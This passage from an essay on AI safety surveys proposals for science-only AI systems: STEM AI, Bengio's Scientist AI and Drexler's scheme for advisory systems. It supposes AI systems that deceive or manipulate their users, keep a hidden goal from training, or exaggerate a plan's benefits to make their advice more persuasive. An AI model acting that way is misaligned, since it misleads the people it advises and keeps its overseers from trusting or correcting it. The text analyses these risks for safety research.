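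Christiano made nearly the same objection in the sceptical comment below Arbital's entry on behaviorist genies. His name appears in a copy of the entry that preserves the commenters' names. He thought people would accept such a large loss of usefulness only if the world became very well coordinated, or a very well-coordinated group took it over, and if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had also failed. He concluded that the idea might become relevant one day but could wait until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about.

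Both objections are about whether anyone would choose a science-only AI over a more capable system. They are weaker when a company wants only a protein designer and can buy a general assistant separately. But the assistant models people, so it could still deceive or manipulate the company even though the protein designer could not.

### Helping to make other systems safe

Yudkowsky acknowledges in his Arbital entry that the restriction on modelling minds would also block a number of obvious ways to make progress on identifying what people value. Hubinger sees a related weakness in STEM AI. Developers might want their first advanced AI to help align a second one, meaning to give it goals that match what people want. STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that he says cannot do this, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires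 thinking about them.

STEM AI might also leave less time for alignment work if the technology it produced sped up the development of other advanced AI systems. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that could help people with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular person's brain on a computer. He says it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would help much.

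The same idea came up in the 2021 audience discussion, where Garrabrant mentioned brain scanning as something a STEM AI might be able to develop. Donald Hobson then imagined running copies of AI safety researchers for a hundred virtual years in five minutes, which would require them to think about ten million times faster than the originals. A group that did this could do a great deal of alignment research without asking the STEM AI to do any.

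A science-only AI could work on the optics of a brain scanner, but building or testing an emulation of a person would give it access to exactly what its developers meant to keep from it, because an emulation is about the most accurate human model there could be. The developers would have to give that work to people or another system, and it might well be the hardest part of the project.

### Learning to reason with and without people

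In 2021, Shah said he would probably bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from humans. He agreed that it was possible for some problems and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he thought it would be much easier for a system to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it through something like evolution.

His bet looks good in late 2026, because the strongest systems at mathematics are general models that first learned from a huge amount of human text. The shift towards general models was already visible at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems after people had translated them into a formal language. In 2025, a version of the company's general model Gemini solved five of six in ordinary language,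 with no translation needed. The problems were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

AlphaProof was not a science-only AI either. It started from a language model, and another language model translated problems written by people into the formal statements it practised on. The purest examples of learning without humans still come from games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy, but the rules of Go define exactly which moves are legal and who has won.

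Systems trained on scientific data have done better in biology. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, and the genome models used in the August 2026 bacteriophage study learned from DNA and designed 16 working viruses. Neither needed to learn reasoning from people. But each handles one kind of problem, for which biologists had already collected large amounts of data. Researchers chose the questions, selected designs to test, and interpreted the results. The models are evidence that a science-only AI can be valuable, but much weaker evidence that it could do science in general.

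Garrabrant suggested that if nobody had worried about AI safety, the field would have concentrated on solving problems and given little attention to human feedback. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

The record doesn't rule out the other route. Developers have put far more money into general models than into anything resembling a general STEM AI, so the comparison mainly shows which route was easier. They also now train general models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a machine can check. This resembles the search on results Garrabrant had in mind, except that it begins with a model that has already learned from people how to reason. Nobody knows how far the same search would get without such a model.

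### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

Bengio and his co-authors try to avoid this loss with their Scientist AI. They aim to make it safe by removing goals while keeping its knowledge of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain what it observes, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. If the fertiliser company asked whether local people would object to its design, the system could in principle work out that they would.

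The proposal also avoids Hubinger's objection. Under the proposal, a Scientist AI would help people with research, including on AI safety, and act as a guardrail on AI agents that others build despite the risks. A guardrail has to recognise when an agent's planned action would harm or mislead someone, which a science-only AI could not do.

A Scientist AI would have most of the knowledge it needed to manipulate people, so if training left it with a hidden goal, its developers could not rely on its ignorance to limit the damage. A STEM AI with the same hidden goal would at least start without a model of humans. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether developers find it easier to keep a system from having goals or from learning about people, and no experiment has compared the two.

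Drexler offers a less drastic way to reduce the motive for manipulation in a system that gives advice. Let v be the value of a piece of advice if the client follows it, and q the probability that the client does. A system that tries to produce good results in the world will maximise

q · v,

so it gains by making its advice more persuasive. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while another is worth 6 and has a 95% chance. The system will recommend the second, because 5.7 is more than 5. It would also gain from exaggerating the second plan's benefits if that raised its chance of acceptance further. Drexler would have the system maximise v alone, the value of the advice on the assumption that the client follows it. It then recommends the first plan and has nothing to gain from influencing the decision, however well it understands the client.

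This works only if training produces a system that maximises v. Drexler warns that competition could work against this, because the advisers that sell best may be those whose advice is most appealing, regardless of its quality. Customers would then be selecting for persuasion, even if no developer had intended it, among systems that already know a great deal about people.
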